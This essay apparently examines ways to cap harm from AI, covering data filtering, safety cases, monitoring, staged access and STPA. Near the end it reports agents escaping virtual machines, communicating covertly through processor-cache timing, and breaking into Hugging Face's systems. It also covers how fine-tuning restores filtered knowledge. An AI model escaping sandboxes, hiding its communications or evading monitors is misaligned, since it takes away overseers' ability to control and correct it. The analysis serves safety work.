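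In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They had an AI model compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be used in weapons. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The stricter of their two filters removed the rest. The looser one used a small AI model to recheck those documents in the last stage of training, and kept the ones it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

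O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology to test what the filtered models knew. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one. In a harder version that hid the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

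Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn anything truly dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After this filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger.

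A filter can remove only what it recognises. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from a collection of English documents because a few contained French phrases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model can similarly develop unsafe abilities from harmless text that has passed a filter.

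Even with a perfect filter, a model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what the filter had removed, although its user could run the same search without the model. Circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text, made models worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But further training on the missing subject, together with a supplied abstract, defeated every combination the researchers tried.

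Filtering also works much better on facts than on conduct. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably keep a model from producing it, and they suspect this is because toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Flattery and lying presumably don't either, so the strategy applies to dangerous know-how but offers little against manipulation.

### Putting the knowledge back

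Anyone who has a model's weights, the file that contains its parameters, can fine-tune it by training it further on material they choose. This can restore what a filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this harder. They filtered out medical documents and also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to train the model to predict some of the removed text less accurately. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. The table compares how much fine-tuning these safeguards withstood, in tokens (words or pieces of words) or in dollars.

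| Test | Model | What the filter removed | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medical documents | Undone with 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medical documents | Undone with 2.1 million tokens |
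| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Proteins of viruses | Undone for $47 to $79 of computing |

Glarou and Jaggi's addition multiplied the fine-tuning needed by twenty, but 2.1 million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text they originally trained the model on.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood training on some 3,000 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's did without suppression. Much of that difference probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted a filter as undone once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions about a narrower subject. A claim that a model resists tampering is therefore hard to assess without knowing how the developer measured resistance.

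Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the greater obstacle. They trained on an existing set of documents that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. A set with real instructions for weapons might be harder to put together. But once one person has assembled such a set, others can copy it for free, so that obstacle could disappear quickly.

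Filtering a model before publishing it thus makes dangerous knowledge harder to obtain but doesn't cap how much the model can hold. The argument for a consequence bound fails at its second premise because the model's stock of dangerous knowledge can grow again. That premise is more likely to hold while a developer keeps the weights private and controls all further training. Even then, nobody has measured how much harm a person could do with the knowledge the filter missed.

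### The ban on undressing apps

Filtering would be a weak defence against fake intimate images, since a model can combine an ordinary picture of a face with a legal picture of a body. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the EU has instead banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

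Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) explains that the ban covers both apps built for undressing people and services without sufficient protection against such use, but leaves legal nudity alone. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority as stressing that the rules concern what a system is for and how people use it, rather than the technology itself.

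Haddon's first strategy suits this harm unusually well, because the image is close to a true injury agent. If nobody makes a fake nude of a woman, she cannot be harmed by people sharing one. Reducing the number of images an app makes of her from ten to five helps her much less, because a single image may be enough to lose her a job.

A law can keep the number at zero only if people obey it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, describes a check by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation on the day the ban began. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. A check on the first day is too early to show whether the ban will work.

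On the same day, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps in their stores, search results and social networks, where people find them. This is separation, Haddon's fifth strategy, and it works even when the maker of an app is outside the EU and ignores its law. It does not affect someone who has already installed an image model on a private computer. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and use.

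### Access in stages, and weights that nobody can recall

Haddon's fourth strategy, slowing the release, can mean giving a few people access to an AI model's riskier abilities before everyone else. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. A program that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to thieves, so it makes sense to give the repairers a head start.

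Staged access limits how many people can misuse a model, but a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, can still do everything with it that an honest tester can. The delay also helps only if defenders use it to repair their software. However, the company can stop at any stage or withdraw access, because the model stays on the company's computers.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up that option. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that once a model is available for download, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the copies. In 2025 they estimated that models with published weights were only six to twelve months behind private ones in ability. If that gap still holds, one company's caution delays wide access to a dangerous ability by about a year at most, unless developers who publish weights are cautious too.

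Filtering and staged access can support each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter sensitive biology out of its model's training data, keep that material in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. This would take advantage of a weakness they had found in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use sensitive material it is given to read. Someone who tricked the public version into answering would get little sensitive information, and the company could close the database without retraining the model.

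### Slowing the spread of messages

The messaging service WhatsApp has limited how its users forward messages, whether a person or an AI model wrote them. In 2019 it restricted forwarding to five chats at a time, and the International Institute of Communications' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding* reports that forwarding then fell by 25%. In 2020 it restricted messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. Digital Trends quotes WhatsApp's own figure of a 70% fall in the number of "highly forwarded messages" after that change.

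Neither figure shows how many people a false story reached. A forwarding limit can shrink a story's later audiences as well as its first, because it applies to every round of forwarding. Suppose each chat contains ten new readers and one reader in twenty forwards the story. If those who forward it choose five chats, every 100 readers produce 250 more, and the story spreads. If they can choose only one, every 100 readers produce 50 more, those 50 produce 25, and the story dies out. But if a more gripping story is forwarded by one reader in five, every 100 readers produce 200 more even with the stricter limit, so the limit slows the story but doesn't stop it.

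*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics in Brazil, and concluded that users could easily bypass the forwarding limits. WhatsApp marks messages that people have forwarded many times, but 59% of the duplicates of marked content did not carry the mark. A copy without the mark presumably escapes the stricter limit too. Political groups probably contain more people determined to spread a message than family chats do, so the limits may work better elsewhere.

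A forwarding limit doesn't help when a chatbot writes to each person separately, because nothing is being forwarded. The chatbot's operator could instead slow it down or limit how much it writes. Whether that would reduce the harm depends on how closely the harm is related to the amount of output.

### Why the amount of output is a poor measure of harm

Two studies from 2026 are relevant here, one on laboratory skills and one on persuasion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they tried to teach themselves techniques for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of the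 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Within the AI group, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. The content of the models' answers seems to have mattered more than the amount of text. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

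This is only weak evidence that the amount doesn't matter. The estimate was so imprecise that heavier use could have been associated with anything from somewhat lower odds of success to more than double the odds. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of heavier use.

The main result has similar limits. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025 and ran without their safety classifiers, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The researchers caution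 against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

The amount of output clearly does matter in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

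Both people and AI models moved opinions more when they made more factual claims. The researchers then made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, each took about a minute and a half to arrive, and the number of claims in a conversation fell by two thirds, from 37 to 12. The model was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. However, it still moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limit, a drop of less than a third.

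A limit on output is therefore worth considering, but it is a weak safeguard. It also applies to each conversation separately, so a campaign can still run thousands of slow conversations at once, using copies of a model that argues as well as elite debaters, who are too scarce to work at that scale.

Persuasion is not harmful in itself. A plea for Save the Children and a swindler's plea for the same £1 could be equally long. In these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so counting claims does not distinguish an honest campaign from a dishonest one. Making a model more accurate would be Haddon's seventh strategy, because it changes the quality of the output rather than its quantity. It would reduce the number of false beliefs, but on this evidence the model might remain just as persuasive.

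The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading limits how long a false belief does harm, but it does not recover money that someone has already handed over. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters.

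### Preparing people, and checking what they order

Haddon's eighth strategy is to make the target more resistant, and the counterpart here is to warn people in advance. Psychologists call one version inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. They explain a manipulative technique, such as inventing an emergency to rush a decision, and show people a weak example before they meet a real one.

The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt how much warnings can help. Participants could barely tell when their partner was inaccurate. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated had not reduced their effect in earlier research. A label gives the reader nothing to do, much like the steel-mill posters that told workers to be careful. A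 warning about a particular trick may work better, but it does not prepare people for other tricks or for an honest-looking list of selected facts.

Advance warning is an active measure because it works only if people remember it at the right moment. Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people without any effort on their part. To screen an order, a DNA synthesis company compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The company can refuse if the customer has no good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

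In Haddon's list, screening is closer to a barrier than to resistance. Like the clerk's payment limit, it works whether the idea came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. It does not cover orders from companies that don't screen, weapons that need no ordered DNA, or dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on the screening list. Screening makes an attack less likely but does not reduce the damage if one happens.

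The trial by Hong and colleagues did not measure how much protection such a check gives, because the researchers supplied the DNA fragments and participants never had to buy them from a company.

### Taking images down

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person shown reports that they did not consent. It covers images made with AI as well as real photographs. The removal requirement is an example of Haddon's ninth strategy, countering damage that has already begun. As with a seat belt, the person it protects has to act, in this case by finding the image and reporting it.

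If copies of an image double every six hours, one copy becomes 256 in 48 hours. If platforms then delete 90% of them, about 26 remain, and these become 256 again within 20 hours. Deleting the image after six hours, when there are two copies, would work far better, but the victim may not know about it by then. A platform can also block new uploads that match a known image, as long as its software still recognises the image after someone has cropped or altered it.

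A company can restore a saved copy of its model, but a victim of a fake nude cannot undo the harm, because colleagues who have seen the picture will remember it. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, made this case for banning the tools, saying that removing content after the harm has happened is not nearly enough.

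Removal still spares the victim some of the harm. Once an image is off the large platforms, a future employer who searches for her name is less likely to find it. But removal does not delete the copies people have saved to their phones, and any of those people can put the image back online.

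## Whether a limit can replace a list of hazards in an AI safety case

A developer with several imperfect safeguards still has to convince other people that the safeguards are good enough together. Companies in many dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

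To write a safety case, engineers usually identify the hazards, estimate and control the risk from each, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then have to argue that the evidence shows the remaining risk is small enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI framework for supporting the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. For instance, if a model fails to break into 50 test computers, a reader still needs a reason to expect it to fail on the next computer.

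They also object to safety cases that begin only when a model is ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests confirm only part of that safety. If a developer's only argument is that it searched a finished model for problems and found none, the argument depends on how well it searched.

### A list that nobody can finish

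A forklift maker can list most of what might go wrong because it knows what a forklift does and roughly where people will drive it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the safety of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Work on general-purpose models is mostly "upstream", because researchers study what a model might do before anyone has settled what it is for. They have no specific setting to examine, so the list of possible failures has no obvious end.

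OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, worked on making the model act as intended over long tasks, monitored whole sequences of its actions, and let users see and control more of what it did. The monitoring and user control might catch a new kind of failure, but the new evaluations were based on failures already seen. When OpenAI later invited outside assessors in, it said it wanted them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

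A safety case that lists 200 causes of harm, with a control for each, offers no assurance about a cause missing from the list. The developer can instead argue that the harm cannot exceed a certain size, whatever causes it, and present evidence for that limit. This argument needs the same four premises as an argument from a limit on energy.

### Two claims, four premises

A business might claim that its purchasing agent can never lose more than $3,000 in payments, because the agent pays from a prepaid balance that only a person can top up. A pharmacy might claim that its chatbot can never seriously harm a customer, because software cuts off every answer at 200 words.

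| Premise | The purchasing agent's $3,000 balance | The chatbot's 200-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the quantity | True of money lost in payments, but not of debts from contracts | True only in that the customer has to read something |
| Only a known amount can reach the target | True if the agent cannot reach any other money | True of one answer, but the customer can ask again |
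| More never does less harm, and the harm at the limit is known | True, since the most the business can lose in payments is $3,000 | False, since a longer answer may include a vital warning, and nobody knows the worst that 200 words can do |
| The limit holds in every condition | True if the bank enforces it and nobody tops up the balance | True if the agent and the customer cannot change the software |

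The business can defend its claim with evidence that someone can check: the bank's terms, a test payment that the bank refused, and a record of every account the agent can reach. It does not have to list misread invoices, forged emails or faults in the model, but it must still consider that the agent might persuade an employee to add money, so it also needs a limit on top-ups.

The pharmacy's limit works perfectly but does not usefully restrict harm, because a one-word answer, "yes", could persuade a customer to take two medicines that are dangerous together.

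The pharmacy could instead let the model choose only from 40 replies that a pharmacist has approved. This is much easier to defend, but the pharmacist cannot approve a reply by reading it alone, because "Yes, that is safe" is true after some questions and dangerous after others. There are also about ten million billion (40¹⁰) possible sequences of ten replies, too many to check. Each reply therefore has to be safe after any question and in any order, which leaves replies such as the shop's opening hours and "please ask the pharmacist". Even those could harm someone who is having a severe allergic reaction and needs an ambulance.

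The chatbot would also lose most of its ability to answer questions nobody prepared for, which is what made a general-purpose model attractive. In both examples, a useful limit comes from the system around the model and depends on knowing how the model will be used. The bounding argument is therefore much stronger for downstream safety than for upstream safety.

### The lists that remain

The purchasing agent's safety case can leave out the causes of harm, but it must list the routes by which harm can leave the system. The prepaid balance would not limit the harm if the agent signed a contract, emailed an insult to a customer or published the company's prices.

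A list of routes is usually easier to complete than a list of causes, because people create most of the routes when they give an agent its tools and accounts. A business that forgets a cause has no control for it, but a forgotten route stays closed if the business blocks every route except those on an approved list.

That advantage disappears if the block can fail or if the computer has a route its designers did not know about. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI moved its most advanced training off the live internet and set its own models to look for ways out. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that keep an agent away from the real one. Agents also found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timing how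 long it took to load. A list of network connections would not have included this channel. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in the virtual machines and added checks for agents trying to collaborate, but agents that shared no hardware could not have communicated through the cache.

The safety case also has to specify which targets the limit protects. The $3,000 balance protects the business but not its suppliers. If the agent orders custom-made goods on credit and then cancels, the business has paid nothing, but a small supplier has goods it cannot sell.

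A limit on each system may also fail to limit what several systems do together. If 50 businesses use the same purchasing agent, and each business's copy can order up to $3,000 of goods on credit, a single flaw could leave one supplier with $150,000 of cancelled orders. Each business could have a sound safety case for its own agent without considering the total. Someone with a wider view, such as the agent's developer or the supplier's bank, would have to set a limit on the combined orders.

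None of these lists stays complete for long. If an employee gives the agent a company credit card, the old safety case immediately becomes wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should follow a system from its design until people stop using it. This matters as much for an argument based on a limit as for one based on a list of causes.

### The trouble with guardrails

AI companies often call their controls "guardrails". Engineers design a roadside guardrail to withstand vehicles of a certain weight and speed, and it works without the driver's cooperation. In AI, people use the word for a bank's spending limit, a filter on a model's answers and an instruction in a prompt, although these controls deserve very different amounts of trust.

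McDermid and colleagues criticised the guardrail metaphor in a white paper, *AI Guardrails*. The University of York's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), suggests that the metaphor may be too simple and that safety engineering may offer more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The white paper separates controls outside the model from those inside it and ranks AI controls on five levels.

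Distinguishing controls outside the model from those inside it is useful because engineers can often inspect and test an outside control without understanding the model. A bank's payment system applies the same rules whether a person or a model requests a payment. But an outside control does not necessarily limit consequences. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers is outside the model, and if it misses a dangerous answer, the user receives the whole answer. Removing dangerous documents from the training data changes the model itself, but comes closer to reducing the hazard than the filter does.

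For that reason, York's ranking cannot replace Haddon's ten strategies, which are ordered by the course of events rather than by merit. A ranking helps a designer choose between controls, while Haddon's strategies help the designer work out what each control does to the hazard, which determines whether it can limit the worst case. A designer could reasonably use both, as long as nobody treats a high rank as a guarantee about the size of the harm.

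The white paper also warns against using a model to guard itself. The risk is common-cause failure, in which both copies fail for the same reason. Suppose a model fails to recognise one dangerous request in 100, and a second copy that checks its answers also misses one in 100. If their mistakes were independent, a dangerous answer would get past both once in 10,000 dangerous requests. If half of each copy's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, it happens about once in 200. A different model might share fewer blind spots, but it could still share some, because developers often train their models on much the same text.

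### Analysing the whole control structure

Safety engineers who follow Leveson regard safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. They would not start from a limit on one quantity, which they see as one constraint among many. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts Leveson's approach to AI. It cites Dobbe's 2022 work on lessons for AI from system safety for the view that analysts have to look beyond the model to the people, automated systems and institutions around it.

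Rismani and colleagues call their method PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It is a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas developed from Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control. Rismani and colleagues tried PHASE on a system that gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The analysis of the insulin algorithm goes roughly as follows.

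1. The analysts decide which losses matter and which part of the system they will examine. The losses here are the patient's death or injury, reduced comfort and autonomy, wasted effort, and money.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The algorithm chooses a dose using its picture of the patient's condition, the pump delivers the dose, and measurements come back.
3. They ask when each action would be unsafe, including when nobody takes it or it comes at the wrong time. One unsafe case is a pump that fails to release enough insulin.
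4. They work out how that could happen, such as through a broken part, a misunderstanding or missing feedback, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

The example shows a weakness in arguing from a limit. A cap on the daily dose limits the size of an overdose, but too little insulin can also kill. The third premise of the bounding argument therefore does not hold, as it did not for the heater that left an elderly resident cold. An engineer looking only for a quantity to cap could easily miss this, whereas the third step of the analysis explicitly covers actions that do not happen.

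PHASE can also reveal hazards that build up from problems no single person considers serious. The people who build an image generator often use data that another group collected, and have no way to report problems back. A reviewer may have too little time to check the data, and the developers may choose a poor threshold for the safety filter. Each group may think its own shortcoming is minor, but together these shortcomings can let a harmful image through.

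Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the ways to harm they found with STPA are not exhaustive, that none of their three cases involved an AI agent, and that the analysts' own values affect the result. They also note that a thorough analysis takes expertise and time, and that a poor one could give false assurance. STPA therefore does not produce a complete list of causes, which the bounding argument is meant to make unnecessary.

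In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for keeping an AI model under control. He found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and he recommends using it to check or supplement existing methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, also argues for a whole-system approach, for both narrow-purpose AI and general-purpose models.

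A spending limit and STPA mostly complement each other. The limit is a constraint that an analyst using STPA might recommend, and STPA is well suited to finding the routes and targets that the limit doesn't cover. The analyst would also check who can raise the limit, who would notice if it stopped working, and whether that person has the authority to act. The limit protects the business against causes the analysts didn't think of.

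A company has to choose between a limit and a list of hazards when it has time for only one. For the purchasing agent, the prepaid balance should come first, because it takes little analysis and fixes the most that can be lost in payments. There is no such figure for the pharmacy chatbot's free-form answers, and analyzing how customers, staff and the chatbot interact would probably prevent more harm than any limit on the length of the answers.

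### What OpenAI now claims

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company described three kinds of safeguard. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment (training a model to act as people intend) makes harmful actions less likely, and security limits what a model can reach or affect. On this description, only security could provide a consequence bound.

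The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. These targets could limit how long an incident lasts after the monitor flags it, but they do not limit the time before that or cover actions the monitor misses.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the complexity added by each new level of ability makes them hard to match to those in aviation or nuclear power.

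The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the sandboxes and everything a model could touch during training, keep records that agents cannot alter, and pause a run automatically when monitoring detects trouble. Testing everything a model could touch amounts to looking for routes. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, although a model in use may reach many more targets. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases that cover only release, and these guidelines have the opposite gap.

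The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would put developers far ahead of current practice. By 18 November OpenAI was claiming more. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to public use. OpenAI's layers of protection are meant to prevent harm, "limit consequences" or alert staff if one layer fails. The document also says the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

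The wording is close to the argument from a limit, but several layers set a limit only if at least one of them caps what an escaped model could do. A developer claiming such a cap would have to name the targets within the model's reach and estimate the worst harm to each. Training without the internet makes this easier by removing most of the routes, but the escapes from virtual machines show that the developer would still have to test the rest.

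On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may surpass human abilities before developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using other evaluations alongside perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

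A limit based on perplexity resembles Haddon's strategy of reducing the amount of a hazard, and it does not require a list of what a more capable model might do wrong. But perplexity does not measure harm, and nobody knows how much damage a model with a given score could do. Two copies of the same model have the same perplexity even if one can only draft payments and the other controls a bank account.
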